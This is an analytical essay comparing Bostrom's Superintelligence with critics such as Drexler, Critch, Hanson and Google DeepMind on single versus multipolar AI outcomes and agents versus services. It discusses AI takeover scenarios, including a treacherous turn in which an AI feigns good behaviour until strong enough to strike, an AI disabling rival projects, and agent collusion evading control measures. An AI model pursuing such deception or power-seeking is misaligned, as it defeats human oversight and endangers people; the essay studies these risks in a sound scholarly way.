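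## One dominant power or several: Bostrom on decisive advantage and multipolar outcomes

Bostrom thought the number of superintelligent powers would depend on the speed of the takeoff, though critics also accuse him of taking it for granted that one AI would end up ruling the world. He opened his fifth chapter by asking whether there would be "one superintelligent power or many" (p. 78). If the takeoff took hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other had started. If it took decades, several projects would very probably go through it at the same time, and perhaps none would ever get far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of months or years could have either result (pp. 78, 82).

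These answers don't support a confident forecast of a single winner. If someone gives a fast takeoff a 20 percent chance, a moderate one 60 percent and a slow one 20 percent, and expects a moderate takeoff to produce a single winner half the time, the overall chance of a single winner is about 50 percent. Bostrom gave no such figures, and anyone who thinks a fast takeoff is more likely will get a higher number.

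In *Book review* (2014), a blog post about *Superintelligence*, Peter McCluskey complained that Bostrom gave a vague but implausibly high probability to a takeoff within days. McCluskey also thought a single winner was less likely than Bostrom did, and he attributed this almost entirely to their disagreement about takeoff speed.

### A six-month lead

Bostrom thought it mattered how close together projects are when they come out of a takeoff, not just how many go through it at the same time (p. 82). In his example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months before its nearest rival (pp. 82–83).

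| Month | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches human level | Six months behind |
| 6 | Three months short of crossover | Reaches human level |
| 9 | Reaches crossover | Six months short of crossover |
| 12 | Reaches strong superintelligence | Three months short of crossover |
| 15 | Has been superintelligent for three months | Reaches crossover |

Both projects are in the takeoff from month 6 to month 12, but the leader finishes while its rival still depends mainly on human programmers. Bostrom concluded that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable the competing projects and make its control permanent (p. 83).

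The nine months before crossover don't affect this result. The leader reaches superintelligence before its rival reaches crossover whenever its lead is longer than the time from crossover to superintelligence. If that stage lasts three months, a four-month lead is enough, even if reaching crossover took thirty years. By Bostrom's definition such a takeoff is slow, and he expected slow takeoffs to produce several powers. His rule therefore holds only if slow takeoffs are also slow after crossover, or if rivals use the extra years to catch up.

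Bostrom's equations for an eighteen-month explosion give a similar result. If the rival follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is about one and a half times as capable as its rival when it reaches crossover, and about 260 times as capable when it has grown a thousandfold, just under eighteen months later. If both systems had kept doubling every eighteen months, the lead would have stayed at 26 percent. A small lead becomes a huge one only if the growth rate keeps rising, and Thorstad disputed that it would.

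To estimate how large a lead to expect, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop (pp. 80–81). The last column of the table below applies his figures to the one-year takeoff in his example.

| Technology | Gap between leader and next, in months | Where the rival would be when the leader finished |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 | Not yet at human level |
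| Fusion bomb | 36 | Not yet at human level |
| Satellite launch | 4 | One month short of crossover |
| Human spaceflight | 1 | Two months past crossover |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 | One month short of crossover |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 | Not yet at human level |

With five of the six gaps, the rival would not have reached crossover. Bostrom concluded more loosely that the gaps were longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one (p. 80).

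Six races between the same two governments are a small sample, and rockets and bombs need factories and test sites that an AI project may not need. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer comparison. Academics discovered two of the main ideas behind modern encryption in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s (p. 82). So a group can keep a purely intellectual lead secret for several years, at least when nobody outside knows there is anything to look for.

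### Keeping the lead

The example also assumes that the rival keeps to its own pace, but the rival might copy the leader, steal from it or poach its staff. Bostrom accepted that imitation usually limits a leader's advantage, and that a government might tax a successful project, seize it or break it up (p. 79). But he thought a follower could fall so far behind that it no longer understood what it was trying to copy. He compared such a follower to a racing cyclist who drops too far back to shelter from the wind behind the riders in front.

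Bostrom also thought an AI would keep secrets better than a company. Companies lose some of the benefit of growing larger because their employees have interests of their own, and an unhappy employee may sell company secrets. The parts of an AI needn't have separate interests, so it could grow without these losses and pursue a secret plan for a long time (p. 79).

Kokotajlo (2019) continued this dispute in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, arguing that there could be a single winner even if AI improves gradually. As he paraphrased it, the usual objection is that no project could produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, which is close to Hanson's objection, and that weaker powers would form coalitions against the leader. In the version AI Impacts published, he recalled replying that a superintelligence could out-innovate the whole world, and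 being told that by then the rest of the world would be having an intelligence explosion too.

This exchange concerns the same gap as Bostrom's example. A superintelligence placed in today's world might well outdo everybody, but its competitors would be other projects a few months behind. Bostrom would find it harder to answer the point about coalitions with a timetable. A rival three months short of crossover may belong to a country with nuclear missiles, and the leader wins only if its new abilities let it deal with those missiles. Bostrom left that argument to chapter 6, which includes a scenario for how an AI might take over (p. 95).

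The winner might also be a government. Bostrom expected states to nationalize any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and perhaps to steal or destroy projects abroad (p. 84). Countries might instead pool their efforts, but he thought this would require a good deal of trust. He recalled that in 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev refused to believe Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile-defence technology when the Americans wouldn't even share milking machines (pp. 86–87).

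### From a lead to a singleton

A power that could take over the world might decide not to. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thought it might have been able to use them to create a singleton (p. 87). Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann recommended threatening or launching a first strike. The US government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin rejected it (pp. 87–88).

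Bostrom explained why an AI might be less restrained than humans about seizing power. People and governments seldom stake everything they have on a chance of doubling it, but an AI might have goals for which twice the resources are twice as good. A superintelligence would also be less confused about the likely results of seizing power, and with a large enough technological lead it could do so while losing little (pp. 88–89).

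His most interesting reason is that conspirators can turn on each other. Suppose a hundred people could take over, and sixty of them could shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Each of the hundred therefore has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. Bostrom wrote that this problem would not apply to an AI that is "a single unified agent" (p. 89).

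Here the two claims that critics attribute to the book, a fast takeoff and a single unified agent, do support each other. An AI made of parts with different goals would have to worry about some of them conspiring against it, so it might hesitate to use its lead, as a human group does. But Bostrom's other reasons for expecting an AI to use its lead don't depend on unity, and he concluded only that a superintelligent power with a big enough lead was more likely than a human one to form a singleton.

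Bostrom didn't treat a singleton as bad in itself, since it can also be a democracy or a set of enforced norms (p. 83). He doubted that anyone would have even a coherent moral objection to a country using a temporary lead to replace arms races with a fair and representative world government (p. 89). In the fifth chapter, he gives an argument that one power will dominate, but he leaves open whether a single AI will rule.

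### A world with several powers

In his eleventh chapter, Bostrom considered the case in which no single project becomes dominant (pp. 159–184). He was interested in it because some people hope that powerful AIs would keep one another in check, and because several powers might emerge even if nobody planned it. He warned at the start that the resulting society was "not necessarily attractive, nor long-lasting" (p. 159).

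Bostrom followed Hanson for most of the economics, and assumed light regulation, secure property rights and a fairly rapid arrival of cheap digital minds (p. 160). If a program that does an accountant's work can be copied, and each copy costs fifty cents an hour to run, no employer has a financial reason to pay a human accountant more. Wages in almost every job could fall below what a person needs to stay alive. People might keep some work because customers prefer a human singer or priest, but Bostrom didn't know how common such preferences would be.

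Bostrom compared workers with horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more valuable, but cars and tractors later replaced the horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s (p. 161). The number later recovered to nearly 10 million because richer Americans took up riding for pleasure (pp. 162–163).

Unlike horses, people can own things. Owners of capital have long received about 30 percent of the world's income, and workers the rest. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to owners, and total income would be enormously larger (pp. 161–162). Someone with a small pension fund could become very rich. Many people own nothing, and even in Denmark and Sweden about 30 percent report negative wealth, but people can also vote. Bostrom thought a single country could give everyone on Earth a generous income by spending the same share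 of its wealth as many countries now spend on foreign aid (p. 163).

That favorable result assumes a constant population. Bostrom argued that for most of history, extra food led to extra children until most people were again living at subsistence level (p. 163). Digital minds could repeat this much faster. If a million programs doubled in number every month, there would be about eight billion after thirteen months.

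*Superintelligence 17*, a later instalment of the reading group's guide to the book, says that Bostrom's population argument depends on how resources are shared. If every new person or program receives a share from a common pool, the kinds that reproduce most will multiply until resources run short, but this needn't happen if parents have to provide for their offspring out of their own wealth. One reader suggested that people could keep resources ahead of population by spreading into space. Another replied that the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially and so will eventually overtake it.

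The digital workers might not have good lives either. Bostrom discussed this under headings such as "Voluntary slavery, casual death" (p. 167) and "Would maximally efficient work be fun?" (p. 169). He also questioned whether competition would preserve what people value ("Evolution is not necessarily up", p. 173). One commenter on *Superintelligence 17* summarised an example: if people make art partly to show off their wealth, an audit might one day demonstrate that wealth more cheaply.

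The chapter ends with ways a singleton could form later (pp. 176–184). A world run by several groups of brain emulations might go through a second transition when somebody built a more powerful kind of AI. Large groups of digital minds with the same aims might outcompete looser organisations, for much the same reason that an AI with loyal parts could outgrow a company. The powers might also sign a treaty strong enough to bind them all.

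McCluskey found the chapter unsatisfying because he expected a second transition, in which AI that improves itself faster would replace any society of brain emulations. He therefore didn't count such a society as a real alternative to what the rest of the book describes. His complaint is fair for emulations but less fair for the pages on wages and capital, where Bostrom wrote about machine workers in general.

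### How much of the argument needs one winner

The critics' best evidence is in the preface, outside these two chapters. Bostrom named the choices of an agent with a decisive advantage as one of his main subjects there. On the same page he wrote that it looks as though "we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it (p. vii). That would follow if the first superintelligence could overpower everyone else, but if it had several equals, people might have a chance to correct the next one.

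His eighth chapter contains the central argument for expecting catastrophe, and he listed a first-mover advantage among its premises (p. 115). In outline, he reasoned:

1. The first superintelligence might get a decisive strategic advantage and shape the future.
2. It could have almost any final goal, so without special effort it probably wouldn't value what people value.
3. With most goals, it would have reasons to gather resources without limit and remove threats, and people are both a resource and a possible threat.

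Without the first premise, the other two describe several powerful machines with strange goals, each of which has to take the others into account. Even the third premise becomes less certain. Bostrom admitted a page earlier that other superintelligences complicate an agent's reasons for seeking resources, in ways that nobody yet fully understood (p. 114).

Much of the chapter's detail depends on the same condition. Bostrom described a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and then, once it is strong enough, "strikes, forms a singleton" and pursues its real goals (p. 119). An AI surrounded by equals might still deceive its makers, but it would gain much less by striking. His paperclip maker also has to be unopposed, because rivals of similar strength would presumably try to stop it from converting the Earth into paperclips. "Mind crime", in which an AI creates conscious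 simulations inside itself and mistreats or destroys them (pp. 125–126), is an exception, because a hundred rival AIs could do that as easily as one.

At the end of the eighth chapter, Bostrom limited his grave concern to "scenarios in which some machine intelligence gets a decisive strategic advantage" (p. 126). On the next page, he began the ninth chapter by supposing that existential catastrophe is "the default outcome of an intelligence explosion" (p. 127). He no longer mentioned the decisive advantage, although an intelligence explosion could produce several powers. This is the closest he came to what the critics describe. He had argued that one power might well win, and he then applied a conclusion about that case to intelligence explosions in general.

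The methods of control in the ninth and tenth chapters vary in how much they depend on a single winner. Bostrom said developers must solve the control problem beforehand and apply the solution to "the very first system to attain superintelligence" (p. 129), which makes most sense if the first system decides everything. But however many competitors a project had, it could put its AI in a sealed environment or install alarms that shut it down. It could also try to give the AI good values, which McCluskey thought was almost as desirable with many AIs as with one.

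One of the methods Bostrom considered relies on laws, trade and the power of others to restrain an AI, as they restrain a rich foundation. He rejected it for takeoffs in which the winner takes all, because no one could enforce laws against an agent that rules the world (p. 131). If several powers did emerge, he still thought the method wasteful. He imagined a billionaire who lets a random word generator choose her foundation's mission, and called the result "not a species-level threat" but a lost opportunity (p. 132).

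By his own comparison, one AI with a bad goal is much less dangerous when others can restrain it. But the comparison understates the danger because it concerns one odd foundation in a society that people otherwise run. If every foundation had a random mission, and foundations also controlled the courts and the police, the billionaire's neighbours would risk worse harm than waste.

In the tenth chapter, Bostrom compared AIs that only answer questions, AIs that carry out orders, and AIs that act freely. He noted that other superintelligences could make a freely acting AI easier to restrain (p. 158). He also suggested building several question-answering AIs and trusting only the answers on which they agreed (p. 147), but these would all belong to one project, so they wouldn't make the world multipolar.

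Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes takes up 26 of the 260 pages of the main text, twice as many as the chapter on decisive advantage (13) and more than twice as many as the chapter on catastrophe (12). *Superintelligence 17* still refers to "the small space devoted to multipolar outcomes", and adds that this probably doesn't reflect a wider consensus that a single winner is more likely or more important. Calling the space small is reasonable if the 26 pages are compared with the 44 on catastrophe and control.

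Bostrom examined multipolar worlds at length, but he didn't go back and work out what they meant for his earlier conclusions. His case for catastrophe in chapter 8 relies on chapter 5 to support its first premise, but it doesn't rely on anything in chapter 11, where he discusses multipolar worlds.

McCluskey noticed this in 2014. He couldn't tell how far the chapters on control depended on a single winner, and he got the impression that Bostrom doubted people could do much about the risks from many superhuman AIs. He wanted to know whether people could influence how such AIs treated weaker minds, or could "bargain for a habitable niche" among them. A commenter called Paul replied that he thought a singleton was unlikely, but that most of Bostrom's problems were just as relevant to a world of many AIs, and he believed Bostrom thought so too. Paul's reply makes it plausible that Bostrom's worry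 applies even without a single winner, but it doesn't supply the missing argument.

### Disaster without a winner

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is responsible.

In one story, competing firms sell software that helps managers make decisions. The software works so well that it replaces most managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another. Soon they can mine, build and manufacture everything they need without human help, and they sell people such cheap goods that nobody can prove in court that the companies do any harm. By the time people understand that the companies aren't working for their long-term good, they are too dependent to stop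 them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

Critch then changed the details, so that in another version software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster, so the others relax theirs to keep up. Each version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

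Nobody in these stories has a decisive strategic advantage, and some of the stories unfold slowly. If they are plausible, Bostrom's conclusion needs only a weaker premise than the one he used. It would be enough for machines as a group to become more powerful than people and stop depending on them.

The stories don't show how likely this is. They also leave some doubt about how much of the harm comes from competition, since Critch gave his companies objectives that nobody fully understood. If the companies' AIs had all cared strongly about human survival, they might have worked together to protect the water supply. Critch accepted that giving every AI such preferences would help, but he thought it arguably necessary to reduce the competitive pressure as well, because a company that held back alone might lose its place to another.

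*Superintelligence* has much more about the first remedy than the second. Bostrom discussed how a race between projects could lead them to neglect safety (pp. 246–247), but most of his control methods are ones that a single project can apply to a single AI.

*The polarity problem*, a draft paper on which outcome to expect, suggests that multipolar scenarios tend to be safer for humanity than a single dominant power, even if the AIs seek power. This is compatible with Critch's stories, since a safer outcome can still be a bad one. If the paper is right, Bostrom's focus on a single winner made the prospects look worse than they would have if he had treated both cases more fully.

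## One agent or many parts: Drexler's objection and Bostrom's collective superintelligence

Drexler, who worked alongside Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in 2019 to a part of the classic picture that applies whether there is one power or many. He wrote that studies of superintelligence had typically treated AI as "a mind in a rational utility-directed agent". Such an agent assigns a number, its utility, to every way the world might turn out, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The model began as an idealised description of how people make decisions.

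Drexler thought theorists still modeled AI on humans, even after they had removed human feelings and values from the model. He thought biology led people to imagine that an advanced AI will exist as an individual, learn from its own experience, rebuild itself, run continuously and pursue goals out in the world. Engineers don't have to build AI that way. For example, a company can train a driving program on the experience of a whole fleet of cars, then send every car the same update.

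Drexler was criticising informal discussions as well as Bostrom's book. He cited Bostrom's remark that human minds form a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds (p. 105), and answered that minds are themselves a tiny cluster in the space of possible intelligent systems. But when he complained that people treat any group of AI agents as one big agent, he said they did so "in informal discussions of AI safety". His report grew out of documents he had circulated from 2016 to 2018, largely in reply to such discussions, so some of his criticism can't be checked against Bostrom's text.

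### Recursive improvement without self-improvement

Drexler called his alternative comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. His main example is translation. A superb translation service might need to know a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, but it takes in one text, produces another and stops. Developers who wanted it to be good and cheap would push it to use its computing power only for translation. He compared this to a racing car, which can't carry a load of passengers and stay competitive.

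The pool of services as a whole would then have general intelligence without any single program having to be good at everything, because the pool can develop a new service when somebody needs one.

AI research is also a collection of tasks, such as designing networks, writing training algorithms, building tests and designing chips. Drexler argued that if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can automate these too, and so speed up AI research. When he wrote, programs were already searching for better network designs and training settings.

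Suppose a laboratory called Harrow has one program that designs networks, one that trains them and one that tests the results. Together they take three months to produce replacements for all three, each 10 percent faster than the old version. No program rewrites itself, and each release stays fixed until it is replaced, but the second round takes only 2.7 months and the third 2.5. If every round brings the same gain, infinitely many rounds fit into 33 months. The arithmetic would be the same if the programs modified themselves. As in Bostrom's equations, the result depends on whether improvements get harder to find.

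Drexler therefore did not object to the idea of an intelligence explosion. He saw no obvious limit to how fast automated research could go, and he thought people had become complacent because they assumed an explosion would require agents that rewrite themselves.

Good's and Bostrom's arguments didn't need such agents either. Good's machines mostly design their successors. Bostrom wrote that a system might improve itself or design a successor, "which, for present purposes, comes to the same thing" (p. 74). If Harrow's three programs together count as the system, Bostrom's account of crossover applies to them unchanged.

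Drexler and Bostrom disagree mainly about goals. Drexler accepted Bostrom's view that intelligence can serve almost any goal (p. 107), but used it to limit Bostrom's claim that most goals lead to gathering resources. An intelligent system can have the goal of translating one page in the next ten seconds, and acquiring a power station would not help it do that.

Joining such systems doesn't necessarily produce an agent. One service can propose plans while another looks for faults in them, and a client can consult either one. The two services have no common utility to maximise, and if both are fixed programs, they can't negotiate a secret deal.

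Drexler didn't claim this would make AI safe. People could assemble services into a dangerous agent, and one might also emerge unintentionally, since evolution produced powerful agents from lesser ones. He hoped that by then the world would have superintelligent services to help contain such an agent.

### MegaEarth

Bostrom's third chapter describes three forms of superintelligence. One works like a human mind but much faster, and another is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. The third is collective superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects together far outperform any current cognitive system "across many very general domains" (p. 54).

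That is a demanding standard. Bostrom said that a 50 percent increase in the world's population wouldn't meet it, and neither would a teaching method that let students finish the school day in four hours instead of six (p. 55). His example of something that would meet it is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication and coordination technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's rank, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. Its civilization would be a loosely integrated collective superintelligence (p. 56).

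A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, another instalment of Grace's guide, doubted that geniuses add up like this. The commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so total output would have hardly changed. Another reader replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. In this reader's own work on graphene, each publishable experiment was much harder than the last. The reader also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

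If scientific output grew only with the square root of population, MegaEarth would still make discoveries a thousand times as fast as Earth. It would fail to count as superintelligent only if extra scientists added almost nothing.

MegaEarth isn't a unitary agent, because its people needn't share any goal. Bostrom also sketched a disaster that doesn't require an agent with a harmful goal. A vast, efficient organisation of knowledge workers might run most businesses and invent most technologies but neglect precautions against existential risks. It would grow explosively for a short time and then collapse (p. 55). He used the example to show that collective intelligence needn't bring wisdom, and didn't develop it into a second route to catastrophe.

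Bostrom thought the people of MegaEarth could move towards becoming "a single large 'mind'" (p. 56) by improving their communications and finding better ways for many people to work on one hard problem. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, he wondered whether the Internet might become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". Vinge's idea of a network that wakes up is much the same.

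Bostrom had a reason to think integration would matter, because some problems may not divide into parts. Loose collectives do well at work that people can divide up and check piece by piece, such as building a space shuttle. But he doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time* (p. 58). A collective could still solve such problems indirectly, by inventing a cleverer kind of mind to solve them.

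Bostrom's main examples of collective intelligence are human ones, such as firms, academic communities and countries (p. 54). He expected at most a slow takeoff from organisations because those run by humans "are confined to work on human timescales" (p. 67). He estimated that humanity's total capacity improves by perhaps a couple of percent a year. At 2 percent a year, a millionfold gain takes about seven hundred years.

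That reason doesn't apply when the members are programs. Harrow's three programs also form an organisation, which might do a year of a human department's work in an afternoon. Bostrom noted that a project could increase its collective intelligence just by running more copies of its program (p. 72). But he gave much less attention to the case that interested Drexler, a fast-improving collective of different AI systems, each with a narrow job.

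### Where Bostrom relied on unity

Bostrom's argument for a single dominant power relies twice on the AI being unified. An AI with loyal parts can grow larger than a company can (p. 79), and "a single unified agent" doesn't have to fear betrayal from within the way human conspirators do (p. 89).

Both steps require a common purpose but not a single program. Bostrom described a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs that share a goal and so avoid the quarrels of human groups (pp. 60–61). A billion copies could pool their memories every hour, so each would know what any of them had learned. Such a clan could count as a collective superintelligence and still be united enough to seize power.

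Drexler's services would lack that loyalty if they had separate and sometimes opposing tasks, but their owners could still use them to dominate everyone else. If Harrow had much better services than its rivals, its directors might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and they would then be the conspirators with reason to fear one another. Separating AI into services therefore lets the owners choose the goals instead of the AI, but it doesn't guarantee a multipolar outcome.

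Unity of purpose matters more in Bostrom's case for catastrophe, where he starts with an agent that has a final goal and works out what it would do to achieve it. The paperclip maximizer has to care how many paperclips the future will contain. A service that designs a paperclip machine on request and then stops has no such goal, so it has no reason to convert the Earth into paperclips.

The word "posited" fits Bostrom best here. In chapters 7 and 8, he reasoned about what a superintelligent agent would want and do without first showing that a superintelligence would have to be an agent. He didn't give reasons for expecting powerful software to behave like an agent until chapter 10.

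### Bostrom's answer to tool AI

People had proposed something like services before Drexler. They suggested building superintelligence as a tool, like ordinary software but more capable, instead of as an agent with a will of its own. Bostrom discussed the proposal (pp. 151–155).

Bostrom first considered whether ordinary software could spread until it covered every task. He thought a modern economy contains too many kinds of work for programmers to write a special program for each, and that some of the work would change before they finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would, he thought, be far more useful, but it would need general intelligence. Drexler's proposal addresses this problem because the pool of services would develop new programs as needed, so programmers wouldn't have to anticipate every task.

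Bostrom's other argument is that a powerful search process may find a solution its programmers never intended. The programmers describe what counts as a solution, and the process finds one without being told how to do the job. In one of his examples, researchers used a search algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

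A more intelligent search process might also plan its own work, and the plan could begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who might interrupt it. The program would then act much as if it had a goal of gaining power, even though nobody had given it one.

In the discussion of *Superintelligence 16*, a reader took Bostrom's argument to be that "a strong enough search process is more or less a goal", and asked whether the two are really the same. Another view in the discussion was that tools seem safer because they are more transparent. Someone who runs a modern constraint solver, a program that finds values to fit a list of conditions, can be fairly sure that no agent will appear inside it while it runs.

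Bostrom took nearly the opposite view of transparency. He wrote that an agent-like structure "can be a way of increasing predictability and transparency". If designers keep a system's values separate from its beliefs, people can at least predict something about the outcomes it will favour. He thought it might be better to build an agent on purpose than to let one emerge by accident from a powerful search.

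Drexler would limit the search instead. If developers bound a task in time and scope, and penalise the system for the resources it uses and for any side effects, seizing more computers lowers its score, so stronger optimisation would keep it closer to the task. This is a good reply when developers know which effects to penalise. They may not, as with the makeshift radio, where nobody had thought to forbid the circuit from picking up signals from the computers next to it.

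Bostrom argued that tools might become agents, so he didn't simply assume that superintelligence would be an agent. But his argument shows only that some powerful search processes are dangerous. It doesn't show that every route to superintelligence involves such a process, and the catastrophe he had described two chapters earlier required an agent.

### Whether agents would win anyway

The blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book review* of Drexler's report, compared services to physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun separately. The idea now seemed like common sense to him, and it worried him that he hadn't thought of it when he read *Superintelligence* in 2014.

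Alexander still had doubts. There are few past examples to learn from when planning a defence against a nuclear attack, so the task may require common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler accepted that some services would need broad knowledge, but denied that this would make them agents. Alexander also suspected that agents might be easier to train. Developers might teach an AI about the world by letting it practise in simulations, as the Go program AlphaGo practised against itself, and the AI could develop drives like an agent's in the process. Finally, people decide which book to read next or whose advice to seek, and Alexander thought an AI that directs its own attention in this way might eventually outperform one that doesn't.

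Alexander's review is misleading about automated AI research. He wrote that fully automating it would be a strange project and nobody's first choice, but Drexler considered automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. Someone who knew Drexler's proposal only from the review could think that giving up self-improving agents also meant giving up recursive improvement.

Hanson saw a resemblance to his own case against a local takeoff. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* he distinguished lumpy innovation, where a few huge advances decide everything, from lumpy tasks, which lose a great deal of efficiency when divided. He had argued in 2008 that innovation is not lumpy in this sense, and Drexler was arguing the same about tasks.

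The critics Hanson quoted expected large lumps. Rohin Shah pointed out that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a single piece had beaten systems assembled from hand-designed parts. He expected comprehensive services to arrive first, since structured approaches tend to work sooner and need less computing power. But he thought a monolithic agent would do better at most tasks once somebody could build one.

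Hanson replied by pointing to the history of companies. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, and then the monopolists to merge into a few giants. Most scholars no longer expect this, even without regulation. A firm gains by making something itself if the work needs tight coordination with the rest of the business, or if a contract can't easily cover it. Otherwise it usually does better to buy from someone else. Hanson thought AI builders would face the same choice. He also thought beginners overestimate how easy it is to make huge programs without internal structure.

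Bostrom's point about loyal parts weakens Hanson's comparison, because loyalty makes it easier to keep work inside the system, so the most efficient system is larger. The comparison is more convincing about problems that loyalty can't remove, such as the difficulty of designing and testing a very large program.

McCluskey, whom Hanson also quoted, said the proposal takes the "self-" out of recursive self-improvement. Drexler had made a similar change to his earlier ideas about nanotechnology, replacing tiny machines that copy themselves with factories that build them. McCluskey found the new proposal only somewhat persuasive. An agent asked to cure cancer might start work right away, whereas Drexler wanted people to break the job into smaller goals and check each one. McCluskey guessed that the checks could delay a cure by hours or by months. He expected most people to accept such a delay,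 but he worried that it could tempt somebody to use an agent. He estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that services and a normal degree of vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

These replies mostly accept that a superintelligence could consist of services. They dispute whether services would remain competitive, which depends on future technology and economics. A unitary agent could still be the most likely outcome even if Bostrom gave too little argument for it in 2014.

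Large language models later provided evidence for both sides. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023 he conceded that this considerably weakened his argument that a unitary system would be more complex to build. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought. But he observed that people were adapting the models to particular tasks, much as his account would suggest. He said he had meant to add to the concern about agents, not replace it, and that he took its importance for granted. This makes his objection to Bostrom less sweeping. On this reading, Bostrom had studied a real danger, but the attention it received had crowded out other forms that superintelligence might take.

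### Google DeepMind's charge against safety research

In December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind renewed the objection in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They wrote that AI safety and alignment researchers had concentrated on individual systems because they assumed "a monolithic Artificial General Intelligence" would eventually emerge. The paper's examples are current methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, giving it written principles to follow and monitoring its reasoning. Tomašev and colleagues named Drexler's services as a precedent for their own view. They were criticising current safety research and its methods, whereas Evans and colleagues criticised the older idea of the singularity.

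Tomašev and colleagues think general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that each fall short of it but together cover the full range of human tasks. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and delegates the work. A second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends. None of them could produce the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to favour such networks, because a business has little reason to pay for the most powerful model when a cheap specialist is good enough.

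The charge by Tomašev and colleagues is only partly fair as a claim about assumptions, because a company that trains one model at a time needs methods for making one model safe, whatever it believes about the future of AI. Their criticism of what those methods leave out is stronger. Agents that behave well separately may collude or fail to coordinate, and responsibility for the result may be hard to trace. Tests of single models also wouldn't reveal that a network had become generally intelligent.

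Tomašev and colleagues propose regulating the network as a market. Agents would trade inside a controlled environment, with verified identities, records that nobody can alter and automatic halts when activity rises too fast. They suggest that transactions between agents may be easier to govern than the hidden reasoning of one powerful mind.

The patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe could still come to resemble the unified agent they want researchers to look beyond. They note that its members may be copies of one base model, which would reduce conflict between them, as in Bostrom's copy clan. They also think a group of agents might act as a coherent entity with motives that its members don't have. A much better program for assigning tasks might even make a network of limited agents generally intelligent all at once, and people might not immediately notice.

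## What introductions, surveys and researchers took the texts to say

Some critics attack a narrower position than the one in Bostrom's book. They may have learned it from retellings of the book. Checking this requires looking at what people later wrote about it.

Some of the earliest evidence suggests that readers did not take the texts to assume a fast takeoff and a single agent. Katja Grace's online reading group went through *Superintelligence* section by section in 2014 and 2015, and its members discussed slow takeoffs and worlds with many powers. They argued about MegaEarth, the multiplication of digital workers and the distance to crossover, and Grace's outline of the fourth chapter kept Bostrom's full range of "minutes to years".

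People who read a long book with a study guide aren't typical readers, though they show that someone who looked for the qualifications could find them. Many others probably met the argument in a shorter form.

### Shorter versions of the argument

Tim Urban explained superintelligence to a general audience in two long essays on his blog, Wait But Why (2015). People who worked on AI risk recommended them. Guan (2015) called them "a perfect primer for the layperson" on the Future of Life Institute's website, and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, included a recording of the first, *The AI Revolution*, in its course materials.

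Urban began the second essay by recalling that machines "might immediately" leap far beyond people once they reach the human level. With "might", Urban kept Bostrom's uncertainty, but "immediately" fits only the fastest of the takeoffs Bostrom considered likely. Urban then drew a "key distinction" between superintelligence that is faster than a human mind and superintelligence that is better in quality. Those are two of Bostrom's three forms, and the distinction leaves out the third, collective superintelligence.

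In *Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Urban also told a story about Turry, a machine that writes friendly notes by hand. Turry kills everyone and then sends out probes to turn other planets into paper, pens and copies of itself. Urban wrote that this was "the exact kind of scenario" that frightened Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

That is partly fair as a statement about Bostrom. He was most concerned about cases in which one machine gains a decisive strategic advantage (p. 126), and Turry has one. But Bostrom's own version of the story, about paperclips, illustrates what could go wrong with an AI's goals. Urban presented the Turry story as what Bostrom feared, so a reader who remembers only Turry will remember one machine with one goal and no rivals.

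Urban did, however, describe human-level AI as building on earlier systems. He wrote that each new specialised AI "quietly adds another brick onto the road" to general AI. Muehlhauser quoted the line in a point-by-point commentary on the essays and thought it too loose.

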